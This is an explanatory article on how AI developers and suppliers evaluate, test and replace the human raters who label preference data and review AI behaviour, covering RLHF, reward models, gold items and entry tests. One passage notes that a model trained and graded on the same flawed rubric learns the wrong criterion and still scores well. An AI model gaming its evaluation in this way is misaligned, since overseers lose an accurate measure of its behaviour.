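# Evaluating and Replacing the Human Raters and Reviewers Who Train and Audit AI

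## Who rates and reviews AI, and what their judgements are used for

Human raters, also called annotators or labellers, are people whose labels, scores or comparisons AI developers use to train an AI system or measure how well it works. Reviewers check an AI system's behaviour, or the work of other raters, for failures. Much of this work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, and developers then use human judgements to steer it towards the answers people want. Evaluating raters means finding out whether their judgements are good enough for the purpose. If they aren't, the developer must choose whether to retrain the rater, change the rater's duties or find a replacement, and must also decide what to do with the labels already in the data.

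Developers need people because many kinds of work have no automatic test. A computer can run code and check the output, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good one looks like, according to Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026). 凤凰网 published the feature in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

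### The kinds of work

The basic task is to compare answers. A worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI products for Google, told the Guardian that she saw a prompt and two sample answers, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rated it for any breach of them. She also had to judge whether an answer's claims were true and whether it cited accurate sources. Casilli (2025) reprinted the Guardian's report in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

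Developers have published a few accounts of how their raters work, which *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects from the documentation of six model families. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had 40 contractors. Each saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt, scored every answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice or sexual content, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. Anthropic's early crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. In a separate project on harm, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* of the two. For later models, developers disclose much less about who their raters are or how they train them.

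Much of the newer work involves rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. Some of the people Dzieza interviewed write rubrics, and some grade other people's rubrics. Others apply a rubric to a chatbot's answers, or write the ideal answer themselves and then explain each step towards it in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Workers also write "stumpers", requests designed to make the model fail. In one kind of project, lawyers, bankers or consultants work in a fictional company and produce a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts. A second team then uses these documents to trip up a model working inside that company. Fortune (2026) reported that contractors at Mercor, a supplier found throughout this trade, grade a model's attempts at jobs such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief.

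Other raters read real conversations. In *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, the screenwriter Fowler recalls a first task that involved reading a user's chat with "the assistant", scoring it from 1 to 5 against a written "bible" of how the assistant should respond, and justifying the score. Labelling harmful content is similar but grimmer work. Rachael Sawyer, a rater at GlobalLogic, helps train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material, according to The Nation (2025).

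A safety reviewer may read conversations that an automatic filter has flagged, or logs from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as running code or sending messages. Reviewing logs takes a different skill from choosing the better of two answers, because a failure may occupy one line among hundreds and most logs contain none.

Finally, people review raters. At GlobalLogic, a second rater judged the same cases as the first, and the two met to reach consensus where they differed. One worker told the Guardian that the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers". If that is at all common, the labels they gave before the meeting are better evidence of how either of them rates than the label they settled on.

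### From one comparison to a trained model

When a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one, the system stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. A ranking produces more data. OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs and dropped the ties. A ranking of four answers with no ties gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36, so a rater who briefly loses attention can add 36 doubtful comparisons to the data.

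The developer then trains a reward model, a model that learns from these records to predict which answer people would prefer. It assigns each answer a number, its reward *r*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for turning two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2.2, that chance is about 90%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as they can.

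In the last step, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. No person needs to look at the new answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the same stored pairs, without a separate reward model.

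Bad judgements enter the data when a rater clicks on an answer, and nothing later in the process marks them as bad. Liu and colleagues model a rater who sometimes judges carefully and otherwise picks at random. If 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and this rater is careful 60% of the time, the chance of a click on A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. A reward model trained only on raters like this would score A higher by about 1.05 in log-odds instead of 2.2, so it would still favour the better answer, but by less than half the margin.

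A fixed habit causes a different problem. If a rater always picks the longer answer, their errors all favor length, and collecting more labels from them only trains the reward model more strongly to score longer answers higher.

Mistakes in rubrics have even wider effects. The column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) in Advisor Perspectives explains that developers use rubrics both to teach models and to evaluate their responses. If developers use the same rubric for both, a model learns to follow any wrong criterion in it and then scores well for doing so.

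Not every rating goes into training. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers' ratings are among many aggregated data points that help it measure its systems, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train an automatic rater, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. The two accounts could both be true if Google doesn't count training an automatic rater as a direct impact. Rating quality matters even when ratings are used only for measurement, because a developer that measures its system badly will also make bad decisions about it.

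### Developers, suppliers and layers

AI developers seldom employ their raters directly. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, Silva found from public documents that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside companies for this work. Amazon appears to use 18 and Google 15. Companies rarely disclose these contracts, so the true numbers are probably higher.

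Silva distinguishes outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service, from crowdwork platforms, where a large pool of people takes on individual tasks or projects. Scale AI and Mercor are both platforms. Scale AI owns Outlier, which pays its contractors per task. Mercor began as a recruitment site and uses AI to interview applicants. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of them, according to the news site bianet. Surge AI, which runs DataAnnotation, competes for the same lawyers, doctors and programmers.

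Suppliers also hire workers from each other. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, as The Verge reported in *Feeding the machine* (2025). An engineer hired this way worked at least two companies away from the model.

Suppliers have further levels within them. GlobalLogic divides its people into generalist raters and "super raters", who usually have a higher degree or special expertise. According to its workers, it had 25 super raters in 2023 and almost 2,000 at the peak. On the platforms, other contractors check the rubrics and model answers, and project managers pass on instructions from someone they call only "the client".

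The published pool sizes count different things, so they are hard to compare:

| Pool | Size | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT | 40 | OpenAI, in Chalkidis |
| GlobalLogic's raters for Google, September 2025 | about 1,500 | workers, in the Guardian |
| Mercor's contractors active in a week | about 30,000 | Mercor, in Dzieza |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk's contractors | over 500,000 | Amazon, in Silva |
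| Scale AI's graduates | over 700,000 | Scale AI, in Dzieza |

The last two figures come from advertising, and people in a pool are not necessarily working. Individual projects involve fewer people, though the investment-research firm Sacra puts Mercor's largest at more than 5,000 contractors.

The layers of contracting also divide the records about any one worker between companies. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, spoke to a woman who trained Meta's AI as an employee of Sama in Nairobi. By her account, she did all her work in Meta's software and Sama's own system tracked only her time, so Meta held the records of the work itself.

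### Why the finished model cannot grade the rater

The raters who label training data can't be judged reliably by how well the resulting model performs. Liu and colleagues explain that a model's performance is an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for the effort of any one rater.

Aggregating many raters' labels makes it hard to detect one careless rater from the trained model. Liu and colleagues cite several datasets in which more than 20% of the preference labels are noise. If a dataset has exactly 20% noise and one rater, who supplies 1% of the labels, stops reading and starts choosing at random, half of that rater's labels will be wrong, but the noise in the whole dataset will rise only to 20.3%. A developer could in principle train the model twice, with and without this rater's labels, but the difference would very likely be lost in the ordinary variation between training runs, and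 training twice would cost far more than the labels did.

The use of data from other models makes it even harder to tell whose judgements shaped a model. The Reboot essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by someone who trains such models, notes that laboratories now use a great deal of text generated by other language models, which were themselves built on human work. A mistake by a rater of an earlier model can therefore reach a later one through text that doesn't identify the rater.

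Many raters have left by the time anyone can test the finished model. Mercor's projects last weeks or months, and Dzieza describes one worker whose project stopped two days after she joined it.

This leaves the rater's labels, scores, rubrics and written reasons as the main evidence. Activity logs are a poor substitute because they don't measure whether answers are right, and they can be wrong even about speed. One Mercor contractor told Dzieza that, to look faster, he switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions and kept working unpaid after he passed the time limit.

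### First measures, and four reasons for a bad score

A gold item is a task with a known answer that the supplier mixes into ordinary work, without telling the rater, to test them. Agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Two further measures apply to reviewers who look for failures. Sensitivity is the share of real failures they catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they flag.

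A reviewer might read 100 gold conversations, 10 of which contain a real failure. If she flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, her sensitivity is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. If a colleague gives the same verdict as she does on 85 of the 100, their agreement is 85%.

None of these numbers shows what caused it. For example, in April 2025 GlobalLogic sent its raters a rule that, in essence, allowed a model to repeat hateful language from the user's own message but not to generate it. A rater might mark such a repetition as a violation when the gold answer is that it is not one. She may have read the rule and misapplied it, which is a lack of skill. Training may help, or she may do better at different work, because skill depends on the task. One super rater had to check answers in astrophysics, of which he had "no knowledge".

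A rater may also judge badly because she didn't read the conversation to the end. Liu and colleagues model this lack of effort as coin-tossing. They don't assume bad intent, and they mention exhaustion as one reason for it. More training won't help a rater who already knows the rule, but checks, better pay for careful work or a shorter shift might.

A dishonest rater deceives the supplier about the work, for example by submitting a chatbot's verdict as their own, which the data companies forbid. Dishonest work can score very well, so a supplier that watches only for low scores will miss it. It also needs a different remedy, because the supplier can no longer trust the rater's other labels without checking them.

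The fourth possibility is that the task is at fault. The rater may still have had last year's guidelines, under which her answer was correct. Raters at GlobalLogic said that the guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. One rater's time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words each. In a survey of 160 American data workers, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said that they regularly got tasks for which they had inadequate training. A union that organises these workers helped to run the survey, and 160 people may not be typical, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but workers interviewed by the Guardian and bianet made the same complaint. Replacing the rater would not help, because her successor would get the same guidelines and the same amount of time.

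## Deciding what counts as a good judgement

A developer scores a rater by comparing the rater's answers with a reference, such as the designers' own answers, established facts or other raters' choices. The same answers can score well against one reference and badly against another, so a score means little until the developer has decided what the rater is there to do.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) showed how much agreement between raters depends on their instructions. The study randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.20 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect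 agreement). The second group used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. A control group got the same question as the second group but only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

The researchers had asked the first group for their own opinions, and people's opinions about hate speech differ, so the kappas alone don't show that the group worked carelessly. As Röttger and colleagues point out, when raters are free to be subjective, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is.

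### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority as members of the public. An invented example shows how the roles differ. A user with toothache has taken 6 grams of paracetamol since the morning and asks a chatbot whether that is all right. A rater compares two answers and picks Answer A, which says bluntly that it is not, that the adult maximum is 4 grams a day, that more can destroy the liver, and that she should get medical help now even if she feels fine. Answer B is longer and kinder, and advises her to call a doctor if she starts to feel unwell.

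**Extension.** The rater stands in for designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves, so she should answer as they would. Their disagreement alone is enough to make a rating an error, and the natural test is a set of gold items with the designers' own answers. If the designers want a gentle tone with worried users and would have picked B, her rating is wrong, even if she knows more about paracetamol than they do. OpenAI described its InstructGPT work in these terms and chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers.

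**Evidence.** Here the rater tells the designers something they don't already know. Suppose they think it 60% likely that B is the safer answer, and the rater is a nurse who picks the safer of two answers 80% of the time. After her vote for A, the probability that A is safer rises from 40% to

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%.

When a rater disagrees with the designers, her rating is informative because of that disagreement. She can still be wrong, but only someone with better access to the facts, such as a toxicologist, can establish that. The best measure of her judgement is the share of her answers that match independently verified ones. Agreement with other raters is also some evidence that she is right, though they may all be making the same mistake.

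Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks. If a rater is asked whether most people would find answer A rude, a survey could show that she is wrong. But if she is one of the people surveyed, she is giving her own view, and she isn't wrong just because the others disagree. Researchers then need to check whether the sample represents the community.

**Authority.** Suppose the developer has drawn 200 adults at random and promised to follow their majority on how bluntly the chatbot should talk about health. A rater's vote counts because she is one of the 200, even if she has no medical knowledge. If 120 people vote for A, the blunter answer, and 80 vote for B, the chatbot becomes blunter, and none of the 80 has made an error. The designers may object to a vote if the person didn't read the answers or was judging something else, but not because of what she preferred. Coyne rejects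 both gold items and agreement between raters as tests here. The developer can check that the sample is representative and that the votes were counted properly.

One objection to the authority role is that the designers pay the raters, write the questions and decide how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them to decide. Such an arrangement is therefore possible, but few existing pools of raters would qualify. Neither OpenAI's 40 contractors nor the experts Mercor selects are a random sample of the public, and a single rater has no such authority.

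Mixing the roles often causes trouble. A developer can't coherently recruit people to represent the public and then drop those who disagree with its staff. It also can't generally ask raters both to copy its designers and to correct them. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want the chatbot to be right about some fact. If they want medically accurate answers above all, the nurse who contradicts their gold item may serve their aims better than the item does.

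Raters can't fill a role that nobody has explained. OpenAI's instructions asked its labellers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that this left unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Low agreement under such instructions may only mean that the raters guessed differently about which standard to apply.

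### Whether there is a judgement behind the answer

All three roles depend on the rater's answer reflecting a judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They sort answers into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and each set of scores comes from one person rating the same reply more than once.

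| Type of answer | Example | Diagnostic | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A normal reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the identical item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
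| Measurement artefact: the answer comes from a fault in the measurement | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Look for high scores on obvious failures, and swap the order of the answers | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater holds a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political remark, rated 63 and 85 | Check that the view survives repetition and rewording and fits answers to related items | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

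If a rater scores 20 items twice, and her two scores are within 15 points of each other for 17 of them, her consistency over time is 17/20, or 85%. When items offer a choice between two answers, a rater who picked by tossing a coin would match herself about 50% of the time.

Rewording a request can greatly change how harmful people rate it. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. On pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

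The format in which raters give a judgement can also change their answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge pairs of chatbot answers both by scoring each answer separately and by choosing between them. The preference implied by a student's scores matched her direct choice only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but in 12% of cases the student reversed her preference. A developer that checks a rater's consistency by comparing her answers across the two formats would therefore underestimate it.

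The diagnostics are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's ratings of an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine. The greeting and the Kanye West reply both failed the repetition test, and the researchers classed them differently based on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe what the raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes.

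Many statisticians would object that an inconsistent rater may just have a weak preference. If she picks A over B 75% of the time, she prefers A, though not strongly, and a reward model can learn this as a reward gap of about 1.1 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading of a constructed preference, but they reply that one can't tell from the percentage alone whether a rater has a weak preference, has no preference, or is responding to something irrelevant such as wording or order.

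Suppose a rater always picks whichever answer appears first, and A happens to appear first 75% of the time. Her choices produce the same reward gap of 1.1, although she has no view about A. Swapping the order would reveal this, but collecting more ratings in the same way would not. A statistical model could include a term for order, but the developer would still need data in which the order varies. The reply is therefore a convincing case for testing some of the ratings, but it doesn't establish that developers should discard every rating that fails. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts on harm, but they leave open whether it produces a better reward model.

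### Why a consistent rater can still answer the wrong question

A rater can pass every consistency test and still measure something other than what the developer intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. With the paracetamol question, the first picks the blunt answer and the second picks the kind one. Each will make the same choice again next month, even if the developer rewords the user's message, so repeating the item shows only that each rater's standard is stable.

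To find the difference, a developer has to ask raters what they think the word means, or have them explain their choices. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three people re-judge 160 pairs from Anthropic's early data and write down their reasoning. Where the three tended to disagree, the researchers attributed 29% of cases to different criteria, such as whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question, and 37% to different thresholds, where people saw the same flaw but differed on how much it mattered. They attributed only 2% to mislabelling. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer who treats all disagreement as error will mostly be correcting people who made no mistake.

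If the developer meant "helpful" to mean "medically useful", it should fix the instructions, and until then it should not penalize the rater who valued comfort. If the developer wanted to learn what users value, it should keep both answers.

### Sorting the items before scoring the rater

A developer can sort items into three groups and score each group differently. It should sort them before looking at the raters' answers. Otherwise it could count any unwelcome disagreement as an error by finding a policy that covers it.

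**Items with a right answer** include questions about drug doses, arithmetic and the accuracy of quotations. Here the rater supplies evidence about a fact, and the developer can score her against an answer it has checked independently. If a rater challenges that answer, the developer should check it again.

**Items governed by a written policy** cover matters such as tone, when to refuse a request and what counts as hate speech under the company's rules. The rater applies the designers' judgement to new cases, so she should be scored on how well she follows their rules. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement on such items as a sign that either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. To find out which, the developer can ask raters to record the rule they used for each label. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), ordinary labelling loses this link.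 Recording the rule adds work, and a rater may choose the label first and then look for a rule to fit it. But if two careful raters cite different rules for the same item, the policy probably needs rewriting.

**Items left to the rater** are common, and include matters of taste and questions on which reasonable people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. They found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In a sample of these pairs, the length of the answers played a part in 38% of disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while factual or other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the material themselves, so the percentages are approximate.

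More than one answer may also be acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of prompts. But it does show that a rater forced to pick one answer may be rejecting another that she also finds acceptable.

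For these items, the rater herself is best placed to identify an error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to do this on a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people labelled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. They stood by 89% of their own, and the researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. This method avoids treating a minority opinion as a mistake, but a stubborn rater can approve everything she wrote and a suggestible one may be swayed by the other explanations.

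Sorting items by type can change whether a rater passes. Suppose 100 items consist of 40 with a right answer, 40 governed by a policy and 20 left to the rater's own judgement. She gets 36 of the first 40 right, applies the policy correctly to 34 of the next 40, and agrees with the designers on 8 of the last 20. If the developer scores all 100 against the designers' answers, she gets 78% and fails an 80% cut-off. She passes with 87.5% if the developer counts only the 80 items she could get wrong.

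## Testing raters against questions with known answers

A developer can test raters with items that have a right answer or that a written policy settles. It can give these items to applicants or mix them unannounced into current raters' work. When nobody can say exactly what score an answer deserves, the developer can make a copy of it worse and check whether raters notice.

### Entry tests

In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it chose the labellers for InstructGPT. Applicants first flagged sensitive content, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled. They then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the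 topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that covered many groups but couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria.

The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on comparisons, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised results. A 75% cut-off is demanding for rankings. In an earlier project on rating summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a typical researcher might have missed the cut-off on similar material.

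OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. The unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (plus or minus 1.5) for the screened ones. If those margins are standard errors, the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance.

The screened labellers' lower agreement doesn't mean that screening made the labels worse. OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers and noticed sensitive content, and such people may not agree with each other. High agreement can also come from a shared shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer. The groups also did partly different work, because only the screened labellers produced training data. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, by similar margins. But the figures show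 that an entry test can't be relied on to raise agreement, and a developer that judged the two groups by agreement alone would have chosen the untested group.

Nvidia's HelpSteer series, a set of public datasets for training reward models, is a more recent example. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that applicants for the first HelpSteer took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, more than 6,400 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. Raters of general questions had no extra requirement.

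Wang and colleagues give strict recruitment as one reason for the high agreement in their data, a weighted kappa of 0.89 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). Their results by category give this little support. Kappa was 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages, so the groups with higher entry requirements did not agree noticeably more than the group without them. Science and code may be harder to judge, though, in which case strict recruitment could still have helped those groups reach the same agreement.

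A bigger problem is that the researchers calculated kappa after removing much of the disagreement. They collected three to five judgements per item, kept the three closest together, and dropped the item if even those were far apart. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3*, a companion paper on written feedback, that the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. That may justify removing them from training data, but a kappa calculated after the removal can't show whether the entry requirements worked.

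Other projects have published their tests and pass marks. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), 787 applicants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, scored 20 samples that experts had already scored on four qualities. To pass, an applicant's scores had to correlate with the experts' at 0.65 or more on every quality, and 167 people (21%) passed. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so an applicant who scores every summary exactly one point lower than the experts still has a perfect correlation of 1. The test can therefore identify people who rank summaries well, but it can't detect whether they score too harshly.

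The content of a test also matters. Raters for *MENLO* (2025), a dataset on whether chatbot answers sound native in 47 languages, took practice tests on tone, fluency and local facts. They needed 80% to pass, and those who failed were retrained. The test examples were in English, so passing showed that raters understood the guidelines, but not that they could tell whether an answer sounded native in their own language.

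A pass mark that is too high excludes good raters. For *CounterCount* (2026), which involved counting things in pictures, researchers set the mark at seven out of eight (87.5%). They calculated that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly excluded about a fifth of excellent raters. For example, a rater who is right 97% of the time gets all eight right with probability 0.97⁸ = 78%, so 22% of such raters would fail. If the test allows one mistake, only 2% fail. The lower mark hardly helps guessers, because each question had four options and a guesser gets seven or more right about once in 2,600 attempts.

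Raters can guess correctly more easily when a question has only two options. One test for *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, asked students to sort five sound science questions from five flawed ones, with eight right answers needed to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for each question would pass 5.5% of the time, while someone who is right 80% of the time would fail about a third of the time. A longer test would pass fewer guessers and fail fewer competent raters.

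Pass rates alone are weak evidence of how good the people who passed are. In a separate test for *SafeTutors*, 24 of 33 crowd workers passed. All 14 applicants passed the test for *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. The pass mark was a kappa of 0.65. These applicants may have been better than those for the summary project, or the tests may have been easier.

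Many research papers give no details of this kind. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information on 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers in language technology. The papers frequently reported how raters were recruited, but often left out whether they were trained and how far they agreed with each other. The model's extraction was imperfect, but it matched the researchers' settled answers about as well as two people matched each other.

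### Making and using gold items

An entry test shows how well a rater judged once, when she knew she was being tested. Gold items can show how well she judges later, while she believes she is doing ordinary work.

The safest source of test questions is the raters' real work. Suppose raters compare health advice, and one real prompt asks for the daily limit of paracetamol. One answer gives the adult maximum as 4 grams and the other as 8. This pair makes a good test question because the second answer is dangerously wrong and the pair looks like everything else in the queue. Questions that applicants have already seen in an entry test or in training materials shouldn't be reused. *SafeTutors* took its test questions from a separate pool for this reason.

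**Confirming the answers.** Several experts should answer each item independently before it is used to test raters. If three experts are each right 90% of the time on two-option items, and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on 73% of items, and their shared answer will be wrong on about one in 730 of those. A single expert would be wrong on one in 10. Real experts make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement will be smaller.

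A language model can save time by drafting the answer key. For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, a model drafted answers to ten background questions for each paper. The researchers compared these drafts with their own judgements and settled differences by discussion. Raters had to answer at least seven of the ten questions correctly before they could judge the videos. It is better for the experts who check a draft to answer the questions before they read it, because someone who reads a plausible wrong answer first may accept it.

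**Mixing in gold items.** *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* made 2% of its items gold, so a rater who labelled 1,000 comments met about 20 of them. A rate this low adds little work but is slow to reveal a problem. A rater who stops reading will label about 50 more comments, on average, before she reaches the next gold item, and she may guess that one correctly. A developer could use a higher rate for new raters and lower it once they have a track record.

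**Scoring.** A developer should score gold items separately for each subject, as well as overall. If a rater gets 38 of 40 gold items right on medical facts and 12 of 20 right on hate speech, her overall score of 83% doesn't show that she needs help only with hate speech. In the study of the uprising, raters who fell below the required standard stopped work, retrained on the kinds of ambiguous case they had missed, and had to qualify again. The team also reviewed the affected batches and redid labels where necessary.

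**Retiring old items.** A developer should keep a record for each gold item as well as for each rater. If raters' accuracy on an item rises from 70% to 98% while their other scores stay the same, the answer has probably leaked and the item no longer tests their judgment. If the raters with the best records keep getting an item wrong, the official answer may be wrong. A policy change can also make a correct answer out of date, so someone has to check the gold items whenever the guidelines change.

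### Choosing items that reveal effort

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two conditions for a good gold item: its answer should be certain, and it should look like the rest of the work. They give the prompt "What is the history of the bed?" as an example that fails the first condition. Two models each wrote a competent short history, and a rater could reasonably prefer either, so no one can tell from her choice whether she read them. An item that looks unusual fails the second condition, because raters may take special care with it.

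Liu and colleagues reached these conditions by modelling a company that pays raters a fixed wage plus a bonus for passing a test on *n* gold items. If raters always worked equally hard, a larger *n* would quickly make the results almost certain. But a rater who knows that a longer test is more accurate can work less hard, until she is only just above the pass mark and chance again affects whether she passes. They proved that, with raters like this, the variance in who gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Increasing the gold items from 25 to 100 would cut it only to somewhat less than half. Real raters seldom know the pass mark or calculate so exactly, so the result is best taken as a warning against expecting too much from a few more items. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

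To find suitable items among thousands, they used a reward model. If the model gives a probability *p* that people will prefer the first answer, its certainty is

certainty = 2 × |p − 1/2|.

A pair with p = 0.99 has a certainty of 0.98, while a pair with p = 0.55 has a certainty of 0.10. The developer takes the most certain pairs as candidates and has experts remove the bad ones. Among the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets the researchers checked.

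That still allows up to one mismatch in ten, so the developer can't skip the expert check. The method is also somewhat circular. If earlier raters favoured long answers, the reward model may score a longer answer well above a better, shorter one. A gold set built from those scores would then penalise raters who correctly chose the shorter answer.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Everyone received a fixed payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both hidden test items right. For 45 people, the test items were two ordinary pairs for which the reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, but with a sentence added to the user's message telling them which answer to select. Survey researchers often use such checks to find people who aren't reading.

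The researchers then compared how well people had done on the other seven pairs:

| Test items | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both tests separated better raters from worse ones, and the ordinary gold items appeared to do so more sharply than the instructed checks. With seven pairs per person, one pair is worth 14 points, so even the larger gap is less than one pair per person. The evidence for preferring gold items is the 4-point difference between the two gaps, which could easily be chance. Its standard error would be about 5 points even if half of each group had passed, which is close to the best case for precision.

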